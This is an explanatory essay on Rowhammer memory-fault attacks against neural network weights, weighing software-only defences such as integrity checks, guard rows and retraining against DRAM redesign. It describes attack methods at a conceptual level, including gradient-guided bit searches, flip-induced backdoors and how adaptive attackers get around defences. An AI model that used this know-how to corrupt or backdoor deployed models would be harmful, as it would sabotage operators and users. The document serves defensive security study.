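# Software-only defences against memory fault attacks on neural networks, and the case for them over DRAM redesign

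## How memory faults change a neural network and where defences can act

A trained neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights. While the network runs, its weights sit in the main memory of a computer or a graphics processor (GPU), and the program combines them with each input to produce an output. Main memory is nearly always DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. A program that activates one part of DRAM very many times can flip bits in a neighbouring part that it is not allowed to access. This flaw, which researchers have studied publicly since 2014, and the method of exploiting it are both called Rowhammer. A bit-flip attack uses such faults to change chosen bits of a stored network, or of the code that runs it, to ruin or steer the network's output.

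Engineers can defend against this in hardware or in software. A software-only defence needs no change to memory chips, memory controllers or processors. One common kind, the integrity check, computes a short signature (a checksum or hash value) from weights known to be good and later tests whether the weights in memory still match it. If they don't, the program can reload the model from a clean copy. Designers of software defences argue that hardware changes take years to verify and deploy, that bits flip more easily in newer memory than in older memory, and that software can go straight into frameworks such as PyTorch, which many developers use to build and run networks. Many memory architects answer that the fault lies in the hardware and should be repaired there, for every program at once.

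### Cells, rows and refresh

A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor and a transistor that works as a switch. The cells form a grid in which each row shares a wire called the wordline and each column shares a wire called the bitline. To read anything in a row, the memory controller (a circuit that today usually sits inside the processor) raises the voltage on the row's wordline. This turns on every transistor in the row and connects the capacitors to their bitlines, and a strip of amplifiers called the row buffer picks up the charge. This step is called activating the row. It disturbs the charge in the capacitors, so the row buffer immediately writes the values back. Further reads and writes to the same row go through the row buffer until the controller lowers the voltage on the wordline. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2-gigabyte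 module whose rows each hold 8 kilobytes, enough for 8,192 weights of 8 bits each.

Capacitors this small leak, so the controller has to refresh every row periodically by reading it and writing it back at full charge. In DDR3, the generation of memory that Kim and colleagues tested, it must do this at least once every 64 milliseconds, the minimum time for which the standard guarantees that a cell keeps its data. A refresh is electrically the same operation as an activation.

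Rowhammer corrupts data between two refreshes. Each activation swings the wordline's voltage up and down, and each swing slightly disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows. A few swings do no harm, because the next refresh restores the lost charge. But enough swings within one refresh window (139,000 in the most fragile of three modules that Kim and colleagues measured closely) can drain so much charge from a vulnerable cell that the amplifier misreads it. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back at full strength.

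Kim and colleagues traced the errors to the switching of the wordline. Repeatedly opening and closing a row flipped bits in other rows, mostly the two beside it, but opening it once and reading from it repeatedly did not. The activated row kept its data because each activation refreshes it. Different rows usually hold data from different programs, so a program could corrupt another program's data by accessing its own, and the one that Kim and colleagues wrote needed no special privileges. Over ten rounds of testing on three modules, between 73% and 78% of the cells that ever failed did so in every round, so a weight reloaded into the same place is at much the same risk as before.

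In 2014, researchers had only hypotheses about how the disturbance spreads from one row to the next. One was that electromagnetic coupling briefly and partially turns on transistors in neighbouring rows. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (Luo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2025) summarises device studies that attribute much of the disturbance to charge traps, which are defects at the edge of the transistor. The traps capture electrons while a wordline is on and release them when it turns off. Some of these electrons drift into the neighbouring cell and lower its voltage, and after enough cycles the cell loses the charge that represented a 1.

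### Why a cell usually flips in one direction

If disturbance only drains charge, a cell can fail only when it starts out charged. A true-cell uses the charged state for a 1, so it flips from 1 to 0, while an anti-cell uses it for a 0 and flips from 0 to 1. Measurements by Kim and colleagues in 2014 fitted this account well. When they filled their modules with a pattern of bits and then with its inverse, virtually no cell failed under both. In modules from two of the three manufacturers, well over 90% of flips went from 1 to 0, and the two such modules that the team profiled consisted almost entirely of true-cells.

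Luo and colleagues tested 96 chips of the next generation, DDR4, and found flips in both directions in every row they disturbed from both sides, even in chips that contain only true-cells according to the usual test. Flips from 0 to 1 took about a quarter fewer activations to appear on average, but at the highest activation count, flips from 1 to 0 were about twice as common. The researchers left open whether the physical models or the test for true-cells was wrong.

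*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) offers an explanation for the direction of bit flips, based on device simulations and further chip tests. If a wordline shares a patch of silicon with a neighbouring cell, repeated switching pushes electrons into the cell. If the wordline only passes by the cell, switching pulls electrons out, and a cell at low voltage can drift up to a high one. When the rows on both sides are active, the position of the charge traps largely determines which effect is stronger. The chip data support this explanation, since across the modules, on average only 1.49% to 6.77% of the positions that flipped did so in both directions.

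A single memory cell usually flips in only one direction, so an attacker can rarely undo a flip by flipping the same bit back. But the same row may well contain some bits that flip from 0 to 1 and others that flip from 1 to 0. This matters because at least one defence, *ModelShield* (a PyTorch integrity check by Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021), bases its security argument partly on the assumption that all bits in a row flip in the same direction.

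### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The damage depends on which bit flips and on how the model stores its numbers. A quantised weight is a small integer, often 8 bits long, that the program multiplies by a scale factor to get the value it uses. In the usual signed format, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 3 is stored as 00000011. If the top bit flips, it becomes 10000011, which is −128 + 2 + 1 = −125. With a scale factor of 0.01, the network then uses −1.25 instead of 0.03. A flip in the lowest bit would have turned 3 into 2, a change too small to notice.

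Unquantised models often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. Leaving aside a few special cases, the value is

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

For 0.5, the fraction is zero and the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126, which gives 2^(−1). If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which 0.15625 becomes 1.25 × 2^125. Every floating-point weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and most trained weights are in that range, so most are vulnerable to the same flip from 0 to 1. Each layer adds up products of weights and inputs, so one enormous weight can swamp the sum, and later layers then take the wrong result as their input. Hong and colleagues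 estimated that in most of the image classifiers they examined, 40% to 50% of the parameters contained a bit that, if flipped alone, could reduce the model's accuracy by more than a tenth.

Quantisation limits the damage from a bit flip, because one flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps of its scale. Engineers have widely regarded quantised models as more robust for this reason. However, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models keep a few small groups of numbers at higher precision, such as the biases (constants added to each sum) of image classifiers and the normalisation weights of language models. In ResNet18, a common image classifier, one random flip among these numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points and changed a median of 54% of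 the network's intermediate values by more than 10%. For one random flip among the quantised weights, the medians were zero and 1%. An integrity check that covered only the 8-bit weights would leave out the numbers where flips did the most damage in this test.

### The usual threat model

Most papers on bit-flip attacks make the same assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do, a threat model that *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) calls conventional. The attacker is an ordinary user without administrator rights, whose program runs on the same physical machine as the victim's network. In a cloud, this can mean two customers with virtual machines on one server. The operating system blocks the attacker's access to the model's memory, so the attacker cannot write to the weights and can only disturb them from neighbouring rows. Abumandour and colleagues further assume that the model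 comes from a trusted source and that the kernel and the framework are up to date and uncompromised. The threat model excludes intruders with administrator rights, who could overwrite the weights directly, along with any check on them.

An attacker may want to ruin the network's overall accuracy, or to force wrong answers on chosen inputs while the network handles others normally. The second kind of attack is harder for an operator to notice.

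Papers differ most in what they assume the attacker knows. Hong and colleagues consider both a white-box attacker, who knows at least part of the model, and a black-box attacker, who knows nothing about it. They also distinguish a surgical attacker, who can flip an intended bit, from a blind one, who cannot control where the flip lands. Yan and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture, weights, gradients, training data and how the defence works, but not the random numbers the defence draws while it runs. Many operators run openly published models, which makes this assumption more realistic. Abumandour and colleagues test an attacker who has recovered the architecture but has neither the weights nor any data. Their attack brought the median accuracy of ten quantised models to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing on a real server whose memory chips had target row refresh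 (TRR), a built-in protection that refreshes the rows next to frequently activated ones. If this result holds up on other machines, keeping the weights secret is weak protection.

### Where a defence can sit

A flip starts in a capacitor and ends in a wrong output, and a defence can intervene at several places on the way.

| Place | What a defence there changes | Example | Software-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
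| Memory chip | The circuits or manufacture of the DRAM | TRR | No |
| Memory controller | The commands that the processor sends to the DRAM | Extra refreshes for rows beside busy ones | No |
| Operating system or hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) | Which data go into which rows, and what the system monitors | Empty guard rows between the data of different users | Yes |
| Machine-learning framework | The program that loads and runs the network | A hash of the weights, checked at run time | Yes |
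| The model itself | The weights or the architecture | Training with weights of only two values | Yes |

The information available to a defence depends on where it acts. The controller issues the activations and the chip carries them out, so a defence in either can prevent the flip and protect every program on the machine, but neither component has a record of what the bits mean. The operating system controls where data go, but to keep two users' data apart it needs to know which rows are physical neighbours. Manufacturers keep that layout confidential (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022, *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM*).

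The framework has no control over DRAM rows, but it can use the fact that the weights of a deployed network normally stay constant, so any change is an error. Integrity checks depend on this. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021), for instance, extracts a signature from the network before deployment and uses it to check the network while it runs. The weights do not stay constant if an operator keeps training the model on the data it serves, a case that Abumandour and colleagues allow for. The signature then has to change with every legitimate update.

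Some defences are hard to classify as software-only. Zhang and colleagues count the firmware updates that Apple, HP and Lenovo used to double the refresh rate as software, which seems fair because the updates change only the controller's settings. They also count a detector that picks up the electromagnetic emissions of hammered memory with a $299 radio receiver, which requires no new chip but is hardly software in the ordinary sense. Some defences for neural networks keep their clean copy in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that certain processors provide, so only machines that already have one can run them without new hardware. A defence designed specifically for neural networks is not necessarily software-only either. *DNN-Defender* (2023) describes one that sits inside the DRAM.

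### Six design criteria

Papers that propose software defences tend to list similar requirements, and six requirements cover most of what an operator would want. This list favours software defences, because the first requirement rules out new memory chips by definition and none of the six concerns protecting the rest of the machine, which a memory architect would probably rank near the top.

1. The defence works on machines already installed. Nobody can backport a new circuit to a chip in use, as Zhang and colleagues note, and servers stay in service for years.

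2. It fits frameworks such as PyTorch. Operators run their networks through these frameworks, and few will rewrite their software for the sake of one threat. Guo and colleagues designed their check so that a programmer can call it with one line of Python.

3. It needs no retraining and costs no accuracy. An operator who has downloaded a finished model often lacks the training data. Yan and colleagues also list reported accuracy losses of about 1.2% to 4.1% for four earlier defences, and *DNN-Defender* makes the same complaint about training-based defences in general.

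4. It adds little time and storage. A check at run time takes its share of the machine on every request, and signatures and clean copies occupy memory of their own. Yan and colleagues consider overheads of 9% to 10%, the figures for two earlier defences, impractical where an application has to respond in real time.

5. It catches a change before anyone uses the output. If the check comes first and the network runs second, a flip can land in between, a gap that security engineers call time-of-check to time-of-use. Guo and colleagues therefore check after the network has finished and before the answer goes back to the user.

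6. It holds against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and plans around it. Published defences are open to attackers too, and a test against an uninformed attacker can mislead badly. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports such a test of weight reconstruction, a defence that spreads the effect of a flipped weight over other weights. The attack's success rate fell from 91% to 33% when the attacker was unaware of the defence, and was 94% when the attacker planned for it. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which deals with networks that control robots, found that protecting only the layer that produces the robot's actions was useless, because an attack rebuilt around that protection moved to another layer and still broke the model with three flips.

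## Memory protections and the growing weakness of newer chips, 2014 to 2020

In 2014, Kim and colleagues found that Rowhammer was already common. They tested 129 DDR3 modules, made between 2008 and 2014 by three large manufacturers, and flipped bits in 110 of them (85%). The oldest module to fail dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 failed. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. Of the three modules the team examined most closely, the weakest had bits flip after 139,000 row activations and the strongest after 284,000. The test rig could activate a row 1.14 million times within one refresh window, about four times as many as the strongest of the three required.

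The number of flips jumped at certain manufacture dates and then fell gradually, and two of the newest modules had at most one vulnerable cell each. Kim and colleagues suggested that manufacturers were moving to new, less reliable processes and then adjusting them until the problem shrank again. Factory tests had missed the problem. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) explain in *RowHammer*, a later summary of the study, that testing for every such error could take days or weeks, because the errors appear only after a very large number of accesses.

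### What the first fixes cost

The quickest remedy was a firmware update that doubled the refresh rate, cutting the interval from 64 to 32 milliseconds. This halved the time an attacker had between refreshes, but the most fragile modules from the three manufacturers in the 2014 survey stopped showing bit flips only when the interval was cut to 8.2, 9.8 and 14.7 milliseconds. Memory is also unavailable while it refreshes. Modules of that period spent 1.4% to 4.5% of their time refreshing, and Kim and colleagues calculated that an 8.2-millisecond interval would raise this to between 11% and 35%.

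Kim and colleagues preferred to refresh only the rows at risk, and to pick them by chance. Under their proposal, PARA (probabilistic adjacent row activation), the memory controller refreshes one of the two neighbouring rows with a small probability p each time it closes a row. Any given neighbour therefore has a chance of p/2. If a bit flips after N activations, the probability that the neighbour gets no refresh in time is

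(1 − p/2)^N.

Each time a memory row is closed, PARA refreshes one of its neighbours with probability p. If p is 0.001 and flipping a bit takes 100,000 activations, the probability of a flip is 1.9 × 10^−22 in one refresh window and 9.4 × 10^−14 over a year of continuous attack. PARA needs no counters, and in simulations of 29 programs it slowed the processor by only 0.2% on average, even with p set to 0.005.

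The protection depends heavily on N. For N = 9,600, which some chips had reached by 2020, the same formula gives an attacker about a 0.8% chance of success per attempt, or about one in 120. A designer can raise p to compensate, but this adds refreshes. PARA also requires a change to the memory controller, which would need the confidential row layout. Kim and colleagues asked manufacturers to disclose the layout and proposed storing it in the small information chip that every module already carries.

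### Error-correcting code on servers

Server memory often uses error-correcting code (ECC), which typically stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a 64-bit word and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. In the worst of the three modules from 2014, 9.7 million words contained one vulnerable cell, 181,856 contained two, 2,248 contained three and 18 contained four. ECC could have repaired about 98% of the affected words, but an attacker needs only a few of the words it could not repair.

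*Exploiting Correcting Codes*, by Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, showed that Rowhammer could do more than crash AMD and Intel servers with ECC-protected DDR3 memory. Many specialists had expected ECC to prevent anything worse than a crash, because an attacker searching for three flips in one word would probably hit two first, and the machine would detect the error and halt. The paper's attack, ECCploit, avoids this by timing memory reads. Reading a word takes measurably longer when the hardware has to repair it, so an ordinary program can locate weak cells without causing a crash.

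They ordered ECC modules with chips from four manufacturers, and one manufacturer's modules suffered silent corruption on both an AMD and an Intel machine. They also checked a public record of bit flips in 14 desktop modules with a type of chip also used in ECC modules. Thirteen of the 14 had flips that ECC could not correct, and ten had flips that it might not detect.

ECC did slow attacks. On one Intel machine, a search for usable bit flips took between six days and eight weeks when the attacker had to rely on timing, whereas it would have taken a minute at most without ECC. VUSec's *ECCploit* (2018) advised operators to keep using ECC, check that error reporting works, and phase out vulnerable memory in the long run. Error reporting matters because the search itself causes errors that a system can log, as *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) points out. But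 the Intel machine in the ECCploit tests did not report corrected errors to its operating system by default, and it kept running after errors that it could not correct.

*ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was the first demonstration of a complete attack on a DDR4 server with ECC switched on. The team produced visible flips on an Intel server with Hynix memory in about two and a half hours, without a crash. They found that two flips in the same codeword are often enough on these servers, because the ECC can "correct" the wrong bit.

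### Target row refresh and its bypass

Memory manufacturers' own defence was TRR, in which the chip tracks the most frequently accessed rows and fits the extra refreshes into the ordinary refresh cycle. The leading manufacturers advertised DDR4 modules with TRR as free of Rowhammer but did not publish how their versions worked. Intel had put a related mechanism into some memory controllers as early as 2014. Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020) found in *TRRespass* that this mechanism was mostly inactive in newer systems, presumably because the chips were supposed to provide the protection.

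Frigo and colleagues tried every standard access pattern on 42 recent DDR4 modules and got no flips, so TRR did stop the attacks that were known when it appeared. They then tested whether chips could keep track of every row under attack, and many could not. By spreading the activations over more rows, up to 19, the researchers flipped bits in 13 of the 42 modules (7 of 16 from one manufacturer, 4 of 12 from another and 2 of 14 from a third). They also succeeded on 5 of 13 mobile phones. In three of the modules, bits flipped even with both TRR and a doubled refresh rate.

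The other 29 modules may also have been vulnerable, since the search was not exhaustive. But one manufacturer's newer modules resisted much better than its oldest, which suggests that its TRR had improved. *TRRespass* refutes the claim that TRR had ended Rowhammer, but it doesn't show that protection built into a chip cannot work. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) described access patterns fitted to individual TRR designs. On modules from all three manufacturers, these patterns caused three to seven bit flips in each of many 8-byte words. Standard ECC cannot reliably correct or even detect that many flips in a word, so adding it to TRR would not have made these modules safe.

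### How far the threshold fell

Researchers had long suspected that newer chips were weaker, and Kim, Patel and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure this systematically across generations, in *Revisiting RowHammer*. They tested 1,580 chips from the three major manufacturers, covering DDR3, DDR4 and LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. For each row, they activated the two neighbouring rows alternately, as fast as the memory allowed, and recorded when the first bit flipped.

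The table gives the lowest count for each group of chips, with the activations of both neighbours added together. In the study, one "hammer" is one activation of each neighbour, so its figures are half as large.

| Memory | Chips tested | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B | Manufacturer C | Lowest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3, older | 172 | 138,400 | 314,000 | 310,000 | 138,400 |
| DDR3, newer | 236 | 170,000 | 44,800 | 48,000 | 44,800 |
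| DDR4, older | 264 | 35,000 | 60,000 | 174,000 | 35,000 |
| DDR4, newer | 388 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| LPDDR4, larger process (1x) | 192 | 86,400 | 33,600 | Not tested | 33,600 |
| LPDDR4, smaller process (1y) | 328 | 9,600 | Not tested | 19,200 | 9,600 |

The lowest number of activations needed to flip a bit was smaller in newer chips of every memory type, and the weakest LPDDR4 chip needed about a fourteenth as many as the weakest older DDR3 chip. The share of vulnerable chips also rose. None of the older DDR3 chips from manufacturers B and C had bit flips within the standard test range of 300,000 activations, but most of their newer DDR3 chips did, as did every DDR4 and LPDDR4 chip in the study.

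Some chips became harder to flip over time, including manufacturer A's DDR3 chips and, in general, manufacturer B's DDR4 chips, although B's weakest newer DDR4 chip was slightly worse than its weakest older one. The researchers thought they might have put some of these chips in the wrong age group, because they did not always know when the chips were made. The trend is even less consistent across memory types. Manufacturer A's older LPDDR4 chips, for example, withstood four times as many activations as its newer DDR4 chips. There is good evidence that successive chips of one type flip more easily, but a buyer cannot assume that the newer of any two products is weaker.

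A rough model explains the trend. Suppose a cell fails once its charge has changed by an amount Q, and each nearby activation changes it by q. The cell then flips after about

N = Q / q

activations. A smaller capacitor holds less charge, which lowers Q. Closer spacing strengthens the interference between a wordline and the cells around it, which raises q. Both changes lower N. Kim and colleagues had added another reason in 2014: finer manufacturing varies more from cell to cell, so a chip contains more unusually weak cells, and the weakest cell determines when the first flip occurs. Disturbance also reaches further in dense chips. In the 2020 tests, flips in the LPDDR4 chips with the smaller process appeared up to five rows from the nearest activated row, whereas in DDR3 and DDR4 they stayed in the rows right beside it.

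Refresh-based protection adds more overhead as the number of activations needed to flip a bit falls. On LPDDR4, 9,600 activations take less than 0.6 milliseconds, so a controller that relied on refresh rate alone would have to refresh every row more than 50 times as often as a 32-millisecond interval requires. PARA remains practical at lower thresholds, but in the 2020 simulations it slowed programs by 8% on average for a chip where a bit can flip after 4,800 activations of each neighbouring row, by 28% at 1,024 and by 80% at 128.

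The same simulations included an ideal mechanism that refreshes a row only just before it would flip, and this reduced performance by about 6% even at a threshold of 128. Memory architects can fairly take this as encouragement, since refreshing the right rows at the right time would keep the slowdown small. Kim and colleagues argued for closer cooperation between memory chips and the rest of the system. They also warned that existing defences try to prevent bit flips without fixing the underlying weakness in the circuit.

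### What the chip tests leave out

For the counts in the table, the researchers switched off refresh, TRR and every form of ECC they could disable during each test, and they filled each chip with the data pattern that produced the most flips. An attacker on a working machine faces all these protections and cannot choose the contents of a victim's memory, so the 9,600 figure doesn't mean that a program can corrupt a phone's memory with 9,600 accesses. However, LPDDR4 chips contain ECC that the researchers could not turn off, which probably hid some flips that occurred at lower counts.

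Each figure also comes from the weakest cell in the weakest chip of a group. Flips are spread unevenly across a chip's columns and between chips, according to *A Deeper Look into RowHammer's Sensitivities* (2021). To damage a neural network, an attacker needs a weak cell that holds an important bit and flips in the right direction, and the lowest count is a poor guide to how often that happens.

A weaker chip can be harder to attack in a real machine, as Kamadan and colleagues found with server memory. On a test rig, they flipped bits in all 30 of their Hynix modules. Modules from 2017 and January 2018 withstood an average of 62,000 to 66,000 hammers before the first flip, while six modules from 2020 and 2021 withstood only 18,000 to 19,000. (A module from 2022 withstood 40,000, another exception to the trend.) Yet those six were the only modules in which the researchers could not flip bits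 on a real server, even with its ECC disabled, probably because they had a different version of TRR from the rest.

### Why memory already sold keeps its weakness

TRR is a circuit inside the memory chip, so a manufacturer can add or improve it only in its next product. As VUSec put it, hardware defects cannot be patched. Firmware can change only what the existing controller supports, such as the refresh rate. Even Intel's controller-based protection relies on the module to store the number of activations its memory can tolerate. If that number is missing, the controller doubles the refresh rate instead. Frigo and colleagues concluded that no reliable solution exists for older hardware.

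This is a strong argument for software on machines already in service, but not for leaving new hardware unprotected. Operators eventually replace their machines, and the next generation could come with a sound repair. But customers who replaced DDR3 with supposedly Rowhammer-free DDR4 may have bought some of the modules that *TRRespass* broke, and they cannot upgrade the TRR in those either. A hardware repair has to be right when the chip leaves the factory, which is harder when the manufacturer keeps the design secret and outsiders can test it only after it goes on sale.

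### Defences in the operating system

An operating system can protect old memory either by refreshing rows that seem to be under attack or by keeping the attacker's data away from the victim's. ANVIL, published in 2016, takes the first approach. Hammering forces a processor to fetch data from DRAM again and again, whereas ordinary programs find most of what they need in the cache, the processor's small, fast memory. ANVIL uses the processor's performance counters to look for this unusual traffic, then reads the threatened rows, which refreshes them. Its designers measured an average slowdown of about 1%.

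In principle, ANVIL protects a model's weights along with everything else in memory, if an administrator installs it and the attack shows up in the counters. In 2020, Kim and colleagues considered the second condition a serious limitation of many software defences, because software cannot track every activation in DRAM.

*CAn't Touch This* (2016), the paper that introduced CATT, criticises ANVIL for relying on an indirect sign of an attack and proposes fixed rules instead. One version finds vulnerable memory and disables it when the machine starts. This could disable most of the memory, because in two of the three modules that Kim and colleagues examined closely in 2014, practically every row had at least one vulnerable cell. The other version changes the memory allocator so that the kernel and ordinary programs use separate regions of DRAM. It leaves a little memory unused at the border,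 but a single empty row there would not be enough on chips where flips appear five rows away.

Separating the kernel blocks attacks that flip bits in kernel data to gain administrator rights. But *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (2017) described an attack that needs no flip in kernel memory. It targets the code of sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, and the paper reports 29 places where a flip could bypass sudo's permission check. Neural networks are also exposed, because a network normally runs as an ordinary program. CATT therefore puts the network's weights in the same region as the attacker's data, where they can end up in neighbouring rows.

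ZebRAM, which VUSec researchers presented in 2018, alternates rows that hold data with guard rows that absorb bit flips. This protects the weights of a network that runs inside a ZebRAM virtual machine. The guard rows take up half the memory, though ZebRAM reuses some of that space as slower overflow storage with integrity checks. Programs that fit into the safe half lose little speed, but a large model may not fit, and its weights would then have to move in and out of the overflow area. The operator also needs a modified hypervisor and has to know the physical order of the rows.

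SoftTRR, from 2022, imitates TRR in a Linux kernel module. It counts accesses to rows near the page tables, the kernel's record of which program may use which memory, and refreshes the page tables when the count gets too high. Unlike a chip with TRR, it is not limited to protecting a small, fixed number of rows, and its reported overhead in time and memory is low. But it protects only page tables. The operating system does not distinguish pages of weights from other program data, so someone would have to specify which pages SoftTRR should add.

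Few operators have any of this protection. Frigo and colleagues described the software defences available in 2020 as complex, expensive or incomplete, and reported that nobody used them in practice.

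## Attacks on stored weights, retraining and checksums, 2019 to 2021

The operating systems in use offered little protection, so anyone who wanted to protect a neural network had to start with the network itself. Researchers first had to find out how much damage a few flipped bits could do.

### Single flips in floating-point models

Neural networks tolerate a good deal of random error. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier test in which an image classifier lost no more than 5% of its accuracy after random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. They wanted to know whether networks also tolerate the worst possible single bit flip. In eight small models that read handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. The same test would have taken about 942 days for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters,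 so in the larger models they flipped only exponent bits, and in the largest only those in a sample of the parameters.

All 19 models had at least one parameter in which a single bit flip removed more than 90% of the model's accuracy. In the five models for which the team counted flips by direction, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1, because a flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent can only shrink a weight. ReLU, a function used in many networks, prevents some of the damage by replacing negative values with zero, which stops a huge negative value from spreading. Replacing ReLU with a function that lets negative values through raised the share of vulnerable parameters in a digit-recognition network from 50% to 99%.

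The team made all these flips by editing the parameters in software, and they simulated the Rowhammer part of the study using a record of real flips in 12 memory setups. They had first built the attack on a physical machine, but decided that results from their own modules would be hard to generalise. In the simulation, an attacker who could target specific bits had to hammer a median of 64 rows to find a usable flip, which takes about 13 seconds at their assumed 0.2 seconds per row. They also simulated an attacker who could not target specific bits, with 25 runs against VGG16 on each setup. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs cut accuracy by more than a tenth, and only six of the 300 runs crashed the program. On the least vulnerable memory, only one run succeeded, but it removed over 99% of the model's accuracy with a single flip.

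Hong and colleagues also tested an 8-bit version of one digit-recognition network. In 49% of the original network's parameters, a single bit flip could reduce accuracy by more than a tenth. The 8-bit version had no such parameters.

### Chosen flips in quantised models

That result made quantisation look like a low-overhead defence. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed that quantisation works far better against accidental flips than against flips chosen by an attacker. Its method, progressive bit search, assumes the attacker knows the weights and has a small batch of typical inputs. It uses gradients, the quantities that guide training, to estimate how much flipping each bit would increase the network's error. It keeps the most damaging flip it finds and searches again.

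The arithmetic of quantised weights largely determines which bits the search picks. If a weight w has the scale factor Δ, bit i contributes 2^i × Δ to its value, so the effect of that bit on the error L is roughly

∂L/∂b_i = 2^i × Δ × ∂L/∂w,

with a minus sign for the top bit. Within any one weight, the top bit has twice the effect of the next one and 128 times the effect of the lowest.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, 13 flips among 93 million bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. A hundred random flips lowered the same model's accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, reducing the smaller ResNet-20 to random guessing took between 7 and 17 flips in five trials. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 made little difference, as the attack then took 7 to 12 flips.

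Rakin and colleagues simulated these flips and assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. Real memory has weak cells only in certain places, and Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) tested in *DeepHammer* whether this would protect a quantised network. They limited the search to bits that their own memory could flip in the required direction, then flipped those bits with Rowhammer on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. The accuracy of all 12 quantised models they attacked fell to about the level of random guessing or below. The number of flips needed ranged from two for MobileNet-V2 to 24 for ResNet-18. VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.2% to 10.8% after 13 flips, which took 66 seconds once the preparation was complete.

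Limiting the search to bits that this machine's memory could flip made little difference, as ResNet-20 needed 21 flips instead of 20. But the module was highly vulnerable, with about 600,000 such bits. When Yao and colleagues used only a thousandth of these, the attack still reached its target on AlexNet and VGG-11 but not on VGG-16 and ResNet-20. A small model such as ResNet-20 occupies few pages of memory (blocks of 4 kilobytes), so there are fewer ways to place an important bit in a cell that can flip. The attacker also had to know the weights and be able to read the model's file. Abumandour and colleagues have since succeeded without either, on DDR4 with TRR.

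### Backdoors on DDR4, 2025 and 2026

A backdoor makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. OneFlip, an attack published in 2025, is designed to create a backdoor in a 32-bit floating-point model by flipping a single bit.

In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran OneFlip on three DDR4 modules, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. One flip may be enough in theory, but an attacker can seldom flip only the intended bit. Hammering flipped others too, and in a floating-point model one stray flip in an exponent can do enormous damage. VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.3% to 75.2%, 52.5% and 66.7% on the three modules, and the trigger worked in 70% to 86% of cases. With ResNet-20, OneFlip did well on the module with the fewest weak cells and much worse on the other two.

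ROBBIN, the attack that Roy and colleagues propose, accounts from the start for all the flips that a module will produce. It achieved a success rate of about 90% on all three modules, again with physical flips, and kept accuracy on ordinary images above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% before. The flips account for only part of that success rate. On ResNet-20, the trigger alone fooled an undamaged 8-bit model in 62% of cases and an undamaged floating-point model in 49%. On the module where the team made this comparison, the flips added 33 and 41 percentage points, respectively.

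ROBBIN does not minimise the number of bits it flips, whereas most defences from 2020 and 2021 assume an attacker who does. It flipped 70 to 86 bits in the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 in the 8-bit VGG-16. The flips exist only in memory, so the backdoor disappears if an auditor reloads the model from disk. An integrity check therefore has to examine the copy that is serving requests.

Roy and colleagues suggest a software defence that tests the memory first and keeps weights out of pages that contain weak cells. On one module, this restored ResNet-20 to 91% accuracy and cut the attack's success to what the trigger achieves alone. The defence needs a memory allocator that can control where weights go, and the share of pages it excludes ranges from 7% on the best module to 61% on the worst. The team has not tested it against an adaptive attacker.

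### Changing the model itself

The first software defences tried to make the network less sensitive to a bit flip. Hong and colleagues capped the values that pass from one layer to the next, to stop a single enormous weight from overwhelming later layers. A fixed cap of 6 cut the share of vulnerable parameters in AlexNet from 47% to 3%, but also cut its accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%. A cap fitted to each layer left 5% of the parameters vulnerable and did not reduce accuracy. Capping works only for floating-point models, since 8-bit networks already clip their values to a similar range. When Abumandour and colleagues added such caps to six quantised classifiers, the success rate of their attack did not change.

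He, Rakin and colleagues proposed binarisation-aware training for quantised models in 2020. The network learns with weights that can take only two values, such as +1 and −1 times a scale factor. A flip can then only reverse a weight's sign. It cannot make one weight much larger than its neighbours, so an attacker has to change many weights. According to Abumandour and colleagues, binarisation raised the average number of flips that progressive bit search needs on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. He, Rakin and colleagues also proposed a milder version, which adds a term to the training objective to pull the weights into clusters without forcing them into two values.

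How much a higher number of flips helps depends on how choosy the attacker has to be. Suppose an attack needs r exact bits, each on a different page, and the attacker can choose among m pages of memory in which each cell is weak with probability p. Abumandour and colleagues estimate the chance of finding a suitable place for every bit as roughly

P = (m × p / r)^r.

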